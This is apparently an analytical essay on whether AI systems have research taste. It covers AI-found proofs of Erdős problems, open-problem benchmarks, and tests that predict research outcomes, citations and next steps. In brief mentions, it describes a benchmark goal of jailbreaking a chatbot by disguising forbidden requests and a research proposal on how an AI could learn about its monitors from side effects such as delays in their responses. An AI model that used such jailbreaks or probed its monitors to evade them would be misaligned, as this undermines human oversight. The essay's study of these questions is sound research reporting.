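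Erdős did better by rescaling the grid. In a grid with whole-number coordinates, each point away from the edge has 16 others at a distance of √65, because 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7². If we shrink the grid until √65 becomes 1, it has about 8n pairs. The number 65 works well because it is 5 × 13, and each further prime of the right kind doubles the number of ways to write the product as a sum of two squares. By using more of these primes, Erdős reached n^(1 + c/log log n) pairs, where c is a constant. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows, and Erdős conjectured that the same holds for every arrangement. OpenAI's model proved that for infinitely many values of n, some arrangement has at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, then showed that δ can be 0.014.

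We can write a grid point (a, b) as the number a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. Erdős's trick depends on how primes factor among these numbers, and primes also factor in many richer systems known to number theorists. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) explains why nobody had found the right way to use them. The natural approach is to choose one richer system and then, like Erdős, use more and more primes. Sawin shows that this gives Erdős's bound again whichever system we choose, so nothing suggests that changing the system could help. The model instead fixed the primes and moved through an endless sequence of ever larger systems, in which each prime splits into more and more factors. Those factors create more unit distances, and a theorem from the 1960s supplies a sequence in which the number of points grows too slowly to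 cancel the gain.

OpenAI gave the model a collection of Erdős's problems, and the model generated the proof in one attempt. People then used OpenAI's coding tool Codex to improve the write-up, and outside mathematicians checked and shortened the argument. Sawin noticed that a single prime was enough, whereas the model had used many. The mathematicians also traced ideas in the proof to earlier papers that the model had not properly cited, and Sawin explained why the method faces serious obstacles on two closely related problems.

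The model's written reasoning shows some evidence of tactical taste. Most experts believed the conjecture, but Arul Shankar, one of the mathematicians, found that the model had spent most of its effort trying to refute it. He attributes this to some combination of good intuition, willingness to try long shots and a predisposition towards constructing examples. We can't tell these apart from a single success, because a model that always looked for counterexamples would also do well on false conjectures, even though it would waste its effort on true ones.

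Other mathematicians put more weight on stamina. Jacob Tsimerman, who had briefly looked for a counterexample himself, had thought of using ever larger systems but considered it "a very scary dynamic" that often doesn't work out. He suggests that AI can explore such approaches for longer without getting overwhelmed. Melanie Matchett Wood believes that the experts behind the paper would have found the counterexample if someone had gathered them to look for one. Nobody had a reason to, since the problem seemed to belong to another field and the conjecture seemed true. If she is right, the model gave the problem attention that people had given to other work, and its judgment needn't have been better than theirs.

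### Two problems out of 68

A list of successes doesn't show how often AI fails. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom quote a lecture in which the mathematician Terence Tao complains that "successes are announced and failures are not". They therefore built a benchmark from open problems. Bloom runs a website that listed 652 open Erdős problems, and he selected 68 conjectures whose resolution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. Each model had one attempt per conjecture, with up to $300 and 72 hours to prove or disprove it in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

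GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 conjectures. The four other models, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, resolved none. Adamczewski and Bloom then gave Astra further attempts, some with larger budgets, and it resolved three more. One of these was a question from 1931 that Erdős called perhaps his first serious problem. The researchers spent over $220,000 in total, including the cost of 172 failed attempts on 56 of the other conjectures.

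The model that scored 98% on Tier 4 scored 3% on problems that nobody had solved. Part of the gap comes from the format, since a model may find a correct argument but reach its spending limit while translating it into Lean. GPT-5.6 Sol scored zero even though it had settled the cycle double cover conjecture, so the benchmark doesn't capture everything a model can do.

Tier 4 scores predicted which model would do best on the 68 open problems. The model that saturated Tier 4 was the only one to resolve any of them, though it resolved just two, which is a small difference. Its Tier 4 score would still have led people to expect too much of a single attempt on an open problem. Judging AI in general by the 3% success rate would have been too pessimistic, since a proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed within months.

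### Can search replace taste?

Taste matters to mathematicians partly because their time is scarce. Someone who spends five years on a hopeless problem has lost much of a career. For AI, a failed attempt on one of Bloom's problems costs $300, and checking whether a proof is correct with a proof checker costs almost nothing. At Astra's success rate, someone could try all 652 problems on his site for about $200,000 and expect to solve about 20, without first judging which were promising. Bloom picked the 68 partly for their difficulty, so the number solved could be higher. Daniel Litt, another of the mathematicians who commented on the unit distance proof, observes that the best autonomous AI mathematics has come from working through whole lists of problems like this, whereas people choose a few questions out of curiosity and try to understand them deeply.

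Search can also replace some of the judgment needed within a proof. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a system that runs many agents in rounds and passes partial results, objections and failed attempts on to the next round. The paper reports that after OpenAI's announcement, the developers gave the system the unit distance problem, using an older model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, without internet access, and that it arrived at the central structure of OpenAI's solution in 15 rounds. Unlike a mathematician in April, however, the developers already knew that the problem was worth the expense.

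Tim Gowers, a Fields medallist, suggests a way to estimate when search becomes too expensive. He measures a proof's difficulty by the shortest set of hints an expert would need to reconstruct it. If the hints take k bits to write down, someone without them could try all 2^k possibilities, so he proposes a measure something like 2^k + t, where t is the time needed to complete the proof once the hints are known. If each try costs $300, 10 bits of hints mean about 1,000 tries and $300,000, while 30 bits mean about a billion tries and $300 billion. A mathematician whose taste supplies 20 of the 30 bits has only 10 left to search for, which again costs about $300,000.

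By this measure, Gowers thinks the unit distance problem was fairly easy. An expert might have made most of the progress after hints to look for a counterexample, generalise Erdős's grid and try number systems of increasing size. He suspects that a famous earlier proof about the number of different distances between points would have needed much longer hints, because it used several surprising ideas. When he first heard about OpenAI's result, he mistook it for a proof of the conjecture and spent an evening wondering whether mathematicians would soon be finished. He was relieved to learn that it was a counterexample, because he could imagine a computer finding one by trying many things and getting lucky.

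Most of the results in the table above are also counterexamples or constructions, which fits his view. The main exception is the Riemann hypothesis, where a mathematician supplied some of the direction. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and that Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites *Quanta Magazine*, which contrasted Alpöge's months of work with Claude with the 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt. Nobody knows yet how many bits Alpöge's guidance contributed. Alpöge released only the Lean code because written versions of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages.

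Checking works extremely well even at this scale. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that dozens of people had compiled the 17 million lines of code within a day. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem was exactly the Riemann hypothesis as defined in Lean's mathematical library, and several proof checkers accepted the proof. The communities declared full confidence in the proof before anyone could explain its main ideas.

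But a proof checker can only establish that a theorem is true. It will accept a proof that 7,914 + 6,033 = 13,947 as readily as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and a system that searched for provable statements without other guidance would mostly produce trivial ones like the sum. Bloom's list solves this problem for AI because Erdős and later mathematicians had already chosen questions worth answering. Search therefore replaces taste most completely when someone with taste has already chosen the problems.

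### Choosing problems and building theory

The refutation of the 3SUM hypothesis shows that a result's importance can depend heavily on what researchers had assumed beforehand. 3SUM is the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The new algorithm reduces the exponent in the running time from 2 to 1.9992, which alone would save about 1% of the steps for a list of a million numbers. Computer scientists care because they had assumed that no such improvement was possible and had used that assumption to argue that many other problems were hard too.

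A result from August 2026 comes closer to testing whether AI can recognise something worth pursuing. Jarred Sumner of Anthropic asked Claude to try the Riemann hypothesis, which says that certain zeros of the zeta function all lie on one line. Claude failed, but it proved that at least about two-thirds of them do (Claude, 2026). Anthropic calls the proof an unintended by-product of the request and reports that Claude volunteered to write it up as a paper. The tomato scientist would need similar judgment to see that the early ripening deserved its own paper. However, mathematicians had been trying to raise this proportion for decades, so Claude did not have to work out for itself that the result mattered.

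Much of a mathematician's creative work is finding what to prove. Litt, whom Adamczewski and Bloom quote, finds that "discovering the statements of crucial lemmas", the intermediate results used to prove a larger one, "is often much more difficult than proving them". A proof as long as Alpöge's must contain many lemmas, so AI can probably find useful ones when the goal is fixed. The goal provides a test, since a lemma is useful if it helps complete the proof. There is no such test for a new definition or theory, which mathematicians value for theorems that others may prove with it years later.

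Solving a problem can even destroy some of its value. A few days before OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes solution, Tao (2026) pointed out that the answer would not radically transform weather forecasting or other practical work. He had hoped that AI would help people solve the problem and prepare the next round of progress, but he feared that a mostly AI-generated solution could contaminate the problem "as a source of further advances". On the day of the Riemann announcement, Tao ranked three new results by how well people had digested them and put the Riemann proof last (*Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Bloom similarly asks whether the unit distance proof taught mathematicians anything about the problem. His answer is "a moderated yes", because the proof revealed an unexpected role for number theory but no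 powerful new geometric tools.

Mathematicians disagree about how long people will keep this part of the work. OpenAI ended its announcement of the unit distance result by saying that "people choose the problems that matter". Shankar thinks the same result already shows AI having original, ingenious ideas. Gowers guesses that AI will soon reach a high level at building theories, formulating definitions and asking interesting questions. His guess deserves some weight because he correctly bet in May that progress would not stall and that AI would soon solve problems that are hard to dismiss as easier than expected. But the results since then don't test this guess, because each answers a question people had already asked. One proposed direct test of theory-building is to see whether an AI that knows only the science of 1911 can find general relativity.

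Conjectures would be harder to score than proofs. An AI system could generate thousands and use a proof checker to separate the true ones from the false ones, but truth is a poor measure of a conjecture's worth. For example, Erdős's unit distance conjecture was false, but it is still one of the best questions he asked.

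## Predicting which experiment or next step will work

Mathematicians may need decades to learn whether a conjecture was worth posing, but researchers often learn within months how a smaller decision turned out, because someone tries the idea and reports what happened. Researchers can therefore test an AI model on some questions of taste by collecting past decisions, hiding the outcomes and asking the model to predict them. A model that predicts well could help people choose between ideas before running the experiments.

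### Which of two ideas will win

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first benchmark of this kind for AI research. Each question describes a research goal and two ideas for reaching it. For example, the goal might be to jailbreak a chatbot (get it to break its own safety rules), and the ideas might be two ways of disguising a forbidden request. The model has to predict which idea did better on most of the benchmarks that researchers used to compare them.

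Both ideas in a pair appear in the same conference paper, because separate papers may use different data or settings, which could decide the winner. Wen and colleagues dropped ties and any pair with results on fewer than three benchmarks. A language model summarised each idea from the paper that introduced it, since researchers often describe rival methods briefly and sometimes unfairly. Sixteen students then checked the 1,585 test pairs against the papers. Over four rounds of cross-checking, the share of wrong labels they found fell from 11% to 2.5%.

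To prevent contamination, Wen and colleagues made sure that at least one idea in every test pair dated from after 1 June 2024, when the training data for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 ended. The system could search for related papers, but only those from before that date. The researchers also told the summarising model to leave out all results.

Researchers rarely publish a method that loses to older ones, so a model could score well by picking whichever idea seems newer. Wen and colleagues' system was about as accurate when the older idea had won. Adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas didn't mislead it either. The team then had a language model propose other shortcuts, such as preferring ideas with more advanced mathematics, and tested 289 of them. Average accuracy was 81% on pairs where a shortcut pointed to the right answer and 69% on pairs where it didn't. The system probably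 uses some of these shortcuts, but it is often right without them.

| Predictor | Test pairs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 without special training | 1,585 | about 52% |
| GPT-4.1 trained on 6,000 earlier pairs, with search | 1,585 | 77% |
| The same trained system | 45 harder pairs | 64.4% |
| Majority vote of five experts | the same 45 | 48.9% |
| Best expert on each topic | the same 45 | 60.0% |
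| The same trained system | 33 unpublished pairs | 63.6% |

The 25 experts worked on language-processing topics they knew, and most had published on them. Their majority vote was right on 22 of the 45 pairs (49%), no better than tossing a coin, while the trained system was right on 29 (64%). The sample is small, so each percentage could easily be off by 14 points. The system beat the best experts by only two pairs, but Wen and colleagues picked those experts after seeing their scores, which inflates the experts' result.

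The experts hardly agreed with one another either. On average, an expert sided with the majority of their group 75% of the time, which Wen and colleagues compare with the agreement between reviewers at a major AI conference. But each expert's own vote counts towards the majority, so even five people tossing coins would side with their majority about 69% of the time. The experts agreed only slightly more than that, and a model that perfectly imitated their opinions would have done badly on this test.

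The experts may still have research taste. They spent about nine minutes on each pair and knew only what was in the summaries. In their own work, they can run a small pilot experiment or ask a colleague who has tried something similar.

The 33 unpublished pairs protect best against contamination, because nothing about the results had appeared online. They come from an earlier project in which researchers spent an average of 103 hours carrying out each idea. Half the ideas came from a language model and half from people. The system predicted 21 of the 33 outcomes correctly, which is promising but could be luck.

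### What counts as guessing?

Wen and colleagues describe 52% as no better than random guessing, but this depends on the scoring rule. Language models often favour whichever option comes first, so the researchers asked every question twice, swapping the order of the ideas, and gave credit only if the model picked the right idea both times. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) uses the same rule and puts random guessing at 25%. These invented examples show how both figures can make sense.

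| Model | Same choice in both orders | Right when consistent | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the first idea | 0% | – | 0% |
| Tosses a coin each time | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Has no insight but never changes its mind | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Has some insight but is easily swayed | 70% | 74% | 52% |

A score of 52% could therefore come from a model that guesses but sticks to its guess, or from one with fairly good judgment that is often swayed by the order of the options. Training may partly teach the model to answer consistently. The rule also puts the AI at a disadvantage in the comparison with people, since each expert answered only once and could expect to get half the pairs right by guessing.

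General progress on benchmarks brought little improvement on this test in 2025. A preview version of OpenAI's o3 had made a large jump on the ARC-AGI puzzles, but o3 was about as good as GPT-4.1, or only slightly better, at picking winning ideas. This is evidence that the rate of progress on benchmarks doesn't predict the rate of progress at picking ideas, at least for models without special training.

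A stronger model gained more from training. Training on the same 6,000 pairs raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from about 52% to 77%, but raised the much older GPT-3.5's only from 45% to 54%. Wen and colleagues suspect that GPT-4.1 benefited from both better reasoning and more recent knowledge of AI research. General ability may thus determine how much taste a model can acquire, even if it doesn't produce taste by itself. A comparison of only two models is weak evidence for this.

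### A small model that beats a large one

Mule and colleagues tested whether a much smaller model could learn the same skill. They collected 11,488 pairs from leaderboards on PapersWithCode, a website that tracked the best results on many AI benchmarks until it shut down. A single leaderboard decided the winner of each pair, rather than a majority across several. After training, an open model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) predicted the winner 77.1% of the time. GPT-5 was right 61.1% of the time without special training, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash 40.7%.

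The models without special training rank as general benchmarks would suggest, with GPT-5 well ahead of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and both ahead of the small open models. But the model trained for the task beat GPT-5 by 16 points, although GPT-5 is far more capable in general. General benchmarks therefore predict the ranking only when none of the models has been trained for the task. This fits what Burnham calls the contingent world, where abilities improve because developers work on them one by one.

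The small model may have learned the habits of a particular field more than how to judge ideas. When Mule and colleagues tested it on 705 newer pairs from outside language processing, such as speech synthesis and predicting the properties of molecules, its accuracy fell by 31 points to 45.7%. GPT-5 also fell, by 15 points to 46.0%, so the new pairs were probably harder, but the small model lost its whole lead. Before training, it had scored no more than 13% on these pairs, so some of what it learned carried over, though part of the gain may have come from simply sticking to an answer.

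The main test also requires less foresight than Wen and colleagues' test. Mule and colleagues kept each idea out of either the training set or the test set, but they did not split the pairs by date. The model could therefore learn from papers published in the same years, and on the same leaderboards, as those in the test. If a new type of neural network swept the leaderboards in 2019, a model trained on some of the 2019 pairs would easily predict the rest, while a researcher in 2018 would have had to predict the sweep in advance. Most of the trained models also favoured the newer idea in a pair when the gap in dates was large. Wen and colleagues' own test pairs provide a fairer check, and the best of the small models scored 67.5% on them.

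The trained model predicted 71% of the winners when the two results were close together and about 85% when they were further apart, which suggests that it did learn something about how good ideas are. Most judges find it easier to pick the winner when the gap is larger, but GPT-5 scored slightly lower on the pairs with the largest gaps than on the close ones. There were only 91 pairs in the largest-gap group, however.

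Neither group had much success getting models to explain their choices. When Wen and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to reason before answering, its accuracy stayed at 48%, compared with 77% when it learned only from the outcomes. In Mule and colleagues' experiments, models that reasoned first eventually reached 71%, but the reasoning of one gradually shrank to unfounded reasons, such as preferring an idea because it was "more recent" when the descriptions contained no dates. As in Moravec's contrast between reasoning and seeing, a model can learn to recognise promising ideas from thousands of examples without being able to explain what makes them promising. Its users then have no way to tell whether a correct prediction came from sound judgment or luck.

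Both benchmarks also define a good idea as one that beats the alternative. Researchers had already chosen the goal and both candidates, so the benchmarks don't test whether a model can judge if a goal is worth pursuing. And the candidate more likely to win isn't always the better experiment to run, as the tomato scientist's swap showed.

### Citations as a measure of importance

Some researchers count citations to judge whether a result matters, and not only whether a method wins. TastyBench, a test introduced in a December 2025 post of the same name, uses citation velocity, the rate at which a paper gathers citations. It started with 200 papers from early 2024 on reinforcement learning for language models, kept 38 that proposed new algorithms, and ranked them by citation velocity over their first 15 months.

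A model then saw a short description of each paper's main idea and compared the papers two at a time. Its choices were used to calculate Elo ratings, which chess organisations use to rank players, and the resulting ranking was checked for correlation with the ranking by citation velocity. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 all did about as badly as weaker open models. Longer descriptions of 300 to 400 words did not help much. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached a correlation of 0.525, equivalent to ordering roughly two-thirds of pairs correctly, but only after reading each paper's full introduction and methods sections, which often discuss the results.

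On this test, general ability did not predict which model would do best. But with only 38 papers, a correlation of up to about 0.3 can arise by chance, so the test is too small to rule out real differences between the models. Every paper also had at least 20 citations, so the models only had to rank successes, not tell them from failures. The test's makers conclude that the models' taste isn't superhuman, but they don't call it worse than people's because no people took the test.

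Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, reached a much more optimistic conclusion with far more data. They define a paper's potential impact as the total number of citations it can expect:

I(p) = E[c₁(p)] + E[c₂(p)] + E[c₃(p)] + …

Here c₁(p) is the number of new citations paper p receives in its first year, c₂(p) the number in its second, and so on, and E is the expected value. Judgment is the ability to pick the paper with the larger I from a pair. In practice, the researchers have to use citations received so far. They built 720,341 pairs from 2.1 million preprints. The papers in each pair come from the same field and period, and one has far more citations than the other. The model receives only titles and abstracts, again in both orders.

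| Model | Without special training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 50.2% | 76.6% |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 63.5% | 81.5% |
| Qwen3, 30 billion | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 68.7% | – |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.6% | – |

The smallest model scores 5.3%, far below random guessing, so its answers must usually have depended on the order of the papers. Accuracy rises steadily with size within the Qwen2.5 family, and GPT-5.4 does best of the models without special training. These results are good evidence that benchmark progress predicts how models rank on this task. Special training then removes most of the differences between models, much as it did for Mule and colleagues. The trained Qwen3 model's 1.1-point lead over GPT-5.4 is within the margin of error for a test of 1,000 pairs.

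Tong and colleagues tested whether models could predict citations, as did TastyBench, but the results were very different, perhaps because the tasks differed. A pair of papers with a large gap in citations is easier to judge than two moderately successful papers from the same narrow field. An abstract also usually reports what the researchers found, while TastyBench's short descriptions gave only the approach. Judging finished papers is a useful skill for an editor, but a scientist has to choose a project before there are any results.

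Some models might also have scored well partly because their training data discussed famous papers. Tong and colleagues checked this with 904 pairs of papers from 2025, later than any in their training pairs. Their Qwen3 model scored 71.7% before training and 83.1% after, slightly higher than on the older papers, and the improvement remained when they kept only papers published after the model's release. Memorisation therefore can't explain most of Qwen3's success. GPT-5.4 is newer, so its training data could have included more about the older papers in the main test.

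### Why citations are a doubtful measure

Tong and colleagues defend the use of citations by drawing on the philosopher David Hume, who held that a standard of taste can emerge from the joint verdict of qualified judges. Each citation adds a little to such a verdict, since researchers tend to cite work they have built on. Citations also cover every field, which no panel of experts could do, and they are free to collect.

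But Tong and colleagues acknowledge that some important papers attract few citations at first. Anyone who counts citations over only a year or two will mark these papers as failures, and a model trained on those counts will learn to avoid them. This probably affects unusual ideas most, because other scientists first need to understand why they matter.

Citations also depend on how many people work on a topic. If a thousand groups study tomato blight and ten study ripening, a routine paper on blight may collect more citations than an excellent one on ripening. Matching papers by field reduces this problem, but Tong and colleagues admit that their categories are still broad. In one of their examples, their model correctly predicts that a new training algorithm will be cited more than a method for producing training data, partly because optimisation methods stay in use for longer. That forecast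 is sensible, but it is mainly about the topic and could be right even if the algorithm were mediocre.

Fame is another possible shortcut, but the evidence suggests it isn't the main one. Tong and colleagues found that training still improved accuracy by 8 to 12 points on pairs of papers linked to the same faculty member and on pairs with closely matched topics.

The model trained on citations also became better at predicting reviewers' scores at a machine-learning conference (88.5%) and the attention that papers receive online (86.3%). Tong and colleagues take this as a sign that the model learned something general about scientific value. It could equally have learned what catches people's interest, which would raise citations, review scores and online attention together. Testing these explanations would require a measure of value that doesn't depend on popularity, such as whether other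 laboratories could repeat the result.

Even a perfect citation count would not measure how much difference a scientist's choice of project makes. When five groups are racing towards the same result, the winner may collect hundreds of citations for getting there a month before the others, but science would have lost little if that group had worked on something else. A scientist with good taste might avoid such races and score lower on citations as a result.

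These weaknesses matter more once a model is trained to pursue citations. Tong and colleagues used one of their judges to train a second model that proposes follow-up ideas. Its ideas beat those of the untrained version in about 80% of comparisons and those of three leading models in 54%. But language models judged these comparisons too, and nobody carried out the ideas. The result shows that a model can learn to write proposals that other models rate as important.

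### The next step in a real investigation

*When AI builds itself*, published by Anthropic in June 2026, describes a test of a more everyday kind of judgment. The experiment used recorded sessions from January to March 2026 in which Anthropic's researchers investigated open-ended problems with Claude Code, the company's programming agent. For example, a researcher might have been trying to find out why a training run kept crashing.

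Anthropic found 129 moments when the researcher pursued a direction that led the session astray before it got back on track. Various Claude models saw the work up to each moment and proposed the next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, decided whether the model or the researcher had suggested the better step. It preferred Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion to the researcher's in 51% of cases, and Claude Mythos Preview's in 64%.

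The selection favours the models, because Anthropic chose moments when the researcher had made a poor choice. Anthropic itself says this isn't a like-for-like comparison. Judging whether AI has caught up with people therefore requires an estimate of what an equally good colleague would score, which may not be 50%.

Suppose two researchers each choose a good next step 70% of the time, and the judge tosses a coin when both steps are good or both are poor. If we look only at moments when the first researcher chose poorly, the second wins outright 70% of the time and wins half of the remaining 30% by coin toss, for a total of 85%. If we look only at moments when the first chose well, the second can win only by coin toss, and does so 35% of the time. The two are equally skilled, but either can look much better or worse than the other depending on which moments we pick.

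Anthropic also ran the second kind of test, on 127 moments when the researcher's next move was already strong. The judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Assuming Mythos Preview scored 64% on detours and 20% on all other steps, it would match the researchers overall only if about two-thirds of their steps were detours. Few investigations can have that many detours, so the researchers were probably still better at choosing the next step.

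The 20% result also suggests that the judge doesn't simply prefer other Claudes' suggestions, since that would have produced a higher figure. Hindsight is a separate problem, because the judge knows how the researcher's choice turned out, but nobody tried the model's. The judge can see the problems a detour caused but not any unexpected bugs the model's suggestion would have run into. This probably helps the models on the detours and hurts them on the strong moves, where the judge has seen the researcher's choice succeed.

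Comparisons between models are safer, because the same judge scored every model on the same moments, but they could still exaggerate the trend. The researchers were working with the Claude models of early 2026, which may have suggested some of the detours. Those models would then tend to repeat their mistakes in the test, while later models might not. The judge could also favour suggestions that resemble its own, which may help some Claude models more than others.

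### Next steps compared with ordinary benchmarks

Anthropic's experiment allows a direct comparison with benchmarks, because METR measured time horizons for some of the same models.

| Model | Better next step than the researcher | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 51% | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 55% | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 64% | at least 16 hours |

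The models rank in the same order in both columns. Opus 4.7 scored 59% on next steps, which also places it where its general ability would suggest. With 129 moments, each percentage has a margin of error of about 8 points, so the gap between any two adjacent models could be chance. Four models in the expected order are stronger evidence than any single gap, and the experiment gives moderately good support to the idea that general ability predicts how one company's models rank.

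The evidence that benchmarks predict the rate of progress is weaker. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview describes a "striking leap in scores" on many benchmarks. According to *Autonomy Threat Models*, a summary of that document, Anthropic's index of general capability had been rising 1.9 to 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on when one dates the change. Next-step scores also appear to have accelerated, rising 4 points in roughly the three months before Opus 4.6 and 9 points in the two months after it. We would expect this if benchmarks predicted the rate of progress, but both increases are about the size of the margin of error or smaller, and nobody knows whether a one-point gain at 51% represents the same improvement as one at 60%.

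Benchmarks were a poor guide to how much research taste a model had. When Mythos Preview appeared, it outperformed the best people on all of Anthropic's automated research tasks, which have fixed goals and clear scores. Yet *Autonomy Threat Models* reports that only one of 18 staff members surveyed thought it could replace an entry-level researcher, and that taste was among the abilities they found lacking. *Section 2*, another summary of the same document, reports similar impressions from outside testers. The model rediscovered four of the five key insights in an unpublished machine-learning project, up from two for Opus 4.6, but it was still poor at judging ideas and testing hypotheses, and it drew overconfident conclusions.

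Anthropic suggests that research taste "might be just another AI capability" that models lack at first and later acquire, as happened with explaining jokes. It also argues that AI rarely advances through sudden inspiration, and that everyday research is largely a series of decisions about what to do next. If so, small improvements in choosing each step could add up to large gains over a whole project. This is plausible for tactical taste, and the trend in next-step scores supports it. But every session in the experiment began with a problem that a researcher had already decided to investigate, so the trend provides little evidence about strategic taste, the ability to choose problems worth investigating.

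A better version of the experiment would be fairly easy to run, because these investigations take place on computers and, unlike a season of growing tomatoes, can be rerun from the middle. Anthropic could copy a session at a random moment, let one copy follow the researcher's next step and the other follow the model's, and see which solves the problem first. Choosing the moment at random would remove the bias towards detours, and running both copies would spare the judge from having to imagine how the model's suggestion might have turned out.

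## Matching the judgment of expert researchers

Researchers can rerun a session on a computer, but they can't easily rerun a four-month research project, and some questions in AI safety and philosophy have no outcome to wait for. In these cases, the remaining option is to compare models' opinions with those of experts. Two groups published tests of this kind in August 2026, and their results seem to conflict. Almost every model did about as well as chance at choosing between research proposals, but models had been getting steadily better at judging arguments for nearly two years. Claude Fable 5 scored highest on the proposal test, and Claude Opus 5 scored highest on the argument test.

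### Collecting opinions on research proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), short for The AI Safety Taste Evaluation, tests whether a model can tell which of two research proposals an experienced researcher preferred. One proposal is to study whether an AI system trying to evade its monitors could learn about them from side effects, such as delays in their responses.

Baig and colleagues started with 93 proposals that researchers had written for Anthropic's Fellows Program, a four-month research fellowship. Claude Opus 4.6 worked out what questions might have prompted them, then wrote new proposals to answer those questions. Several rounds of selection left 135 proposals, three for each of 45 questions.

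Ten AI safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, scored the proposals from 1 (typical of a language model) to 5 (worthy of a full-time safety researcher). Four of them scored each set of three proposals and rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The table shows how often a researcher's preferences matched those of the two people in the other pair, who had not heard that researcher's discussion.

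| Researcher's confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| Any | 53% | 49% |

Baig and colleagues report that discussion and confidence filtering together raised agreement from 53% to 68%, while filtering alone raised it to 59% and discussion alone didn't raise it. Averaging the two partners' original scores gave only 57%, so confident researchers seem to have gained from the discussion itself, not just from cancelling out each other's errors. But the 68% comes from only about 60 comparisons, so it could easily be off by 12 points.

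Recordings of the discussions suggest why talking might help. In 17% of 129 disagreements, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in another 9%, one did not know about relevant earlier work. A colleague can quickly correct such mistakes. Other disagreements are harder to resolve. In 23% of cases, the researchers disagreed about factual questions, such as how well a technique would work in new settings. In 21%, they gave different weight to importance, novelty and feasibility. For example, one researcher liked a proposal as a simple first step, her partner found it unoriginal, and neither changed the other's mind. Such conversations may also teach people which of their opinions are controversial, making their later reports of "strong confidence" more informative.

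### Where the 77% comes from

For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart, with strong confidence in both scores after discussion. That researcher's preference counted as the correct answer. This produced 166 pairs, but one proposal appeared in 40 of them, so they limited each proposal to ten appearances. That left 92 pairs made from 50 proposals. The two proposals answer the same question in 18 of these pairs and different questions in the other 74.

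To estimate how well people would do, Baig and colleagues needed the opinions of researchers who had not discussed the proposals with the person who set the answer. When no such researcher had read both proposals in a pair, which was often the case, the team drew an outside researcher's score for each proposal separately and checked whether the answer favoured the one with the higher score. After leaving out ties, they could do this for 85 pairs, and the outsiders agreed with the answer in 77% of them.

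Baig and colleagues' estimate of 77% depends heavily on which pairs they use. Other ways of limiting repeated proposals give estimates from 70% to 82%. *TASTE*, their summary on the forum LessWrong, reports 83% agreement on the 50 pairs where a single outsider had scored both proposals. They think 77% is slightly too low, because a 3 from a harsh marker may mean the same as a 4 from a generous one. However, they checked their filters on the same ratings they used for the estimate, which could make it too high.

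One researcher set the answer for 38 of the 92 pairs and another for 27, so a model's score depends mainly on how well it matches those two people's judgment.

### Nineteen models and a coin

The models received the same instructions as the researchers and had to predict which of two proposals a particular researcher had scored higher. Baig and colleagues asked about each pair in both orders, with and without the original question, and averaged the answers. The table also includes some models' scores on Epoch AI's general index.

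| Model | General index | TASTE |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 161.0 | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 158.3 | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 155.1 | 41% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 149.6 | 54% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 142.9 | 56% |

Random guessing on 92 pairs gives an average score of 50%, with a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 92), or 5.2 percentage points. About 95% of random scores fall between 40% and 60%. Fable 5 scored at the top edge of this range, and the other 18 models scored inside it.

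Even Fable 5's score is less impressive than it looks, because it is the best of 19. If 19 people each tossed a coin for each of the 92 pairs, there would be about an even chance that at least one would score 60% or more. The 19 models' scores average 52% with a standard deviation of 5.1 points, almost exactly what we would expect from coin tosses. The comparison is imperfect because the models often make the same choices, while coin tosses are independent.

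Some pairs also share proposals, which makes the range of scores expected from guessing wider than 40% to 60%. Four proposals appear ten times each, so a model that misjudges one of them can get up to ten pairs wrong. When Baig and colleagues removed the pairs containing these four, Haiku 4.5 fell from 56% to 40%. Fable 5 scored 62% on the remaining 52 pairs, and human agreement was about 70%. With so few pairs, random guessing could score up to 64%, and the gap between Fable 5 and people could also be due to chance.

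The best sign that Fable 5 has some real ability is that it did better when it thought for longer. Its score rose from 48% at the lowest effort setting to 60% at the highest, and from 46% to 58% when it had to score each proposal separately. No other model improved in both formats. The two results are not independent, because both use the same answers from the same few researchers.

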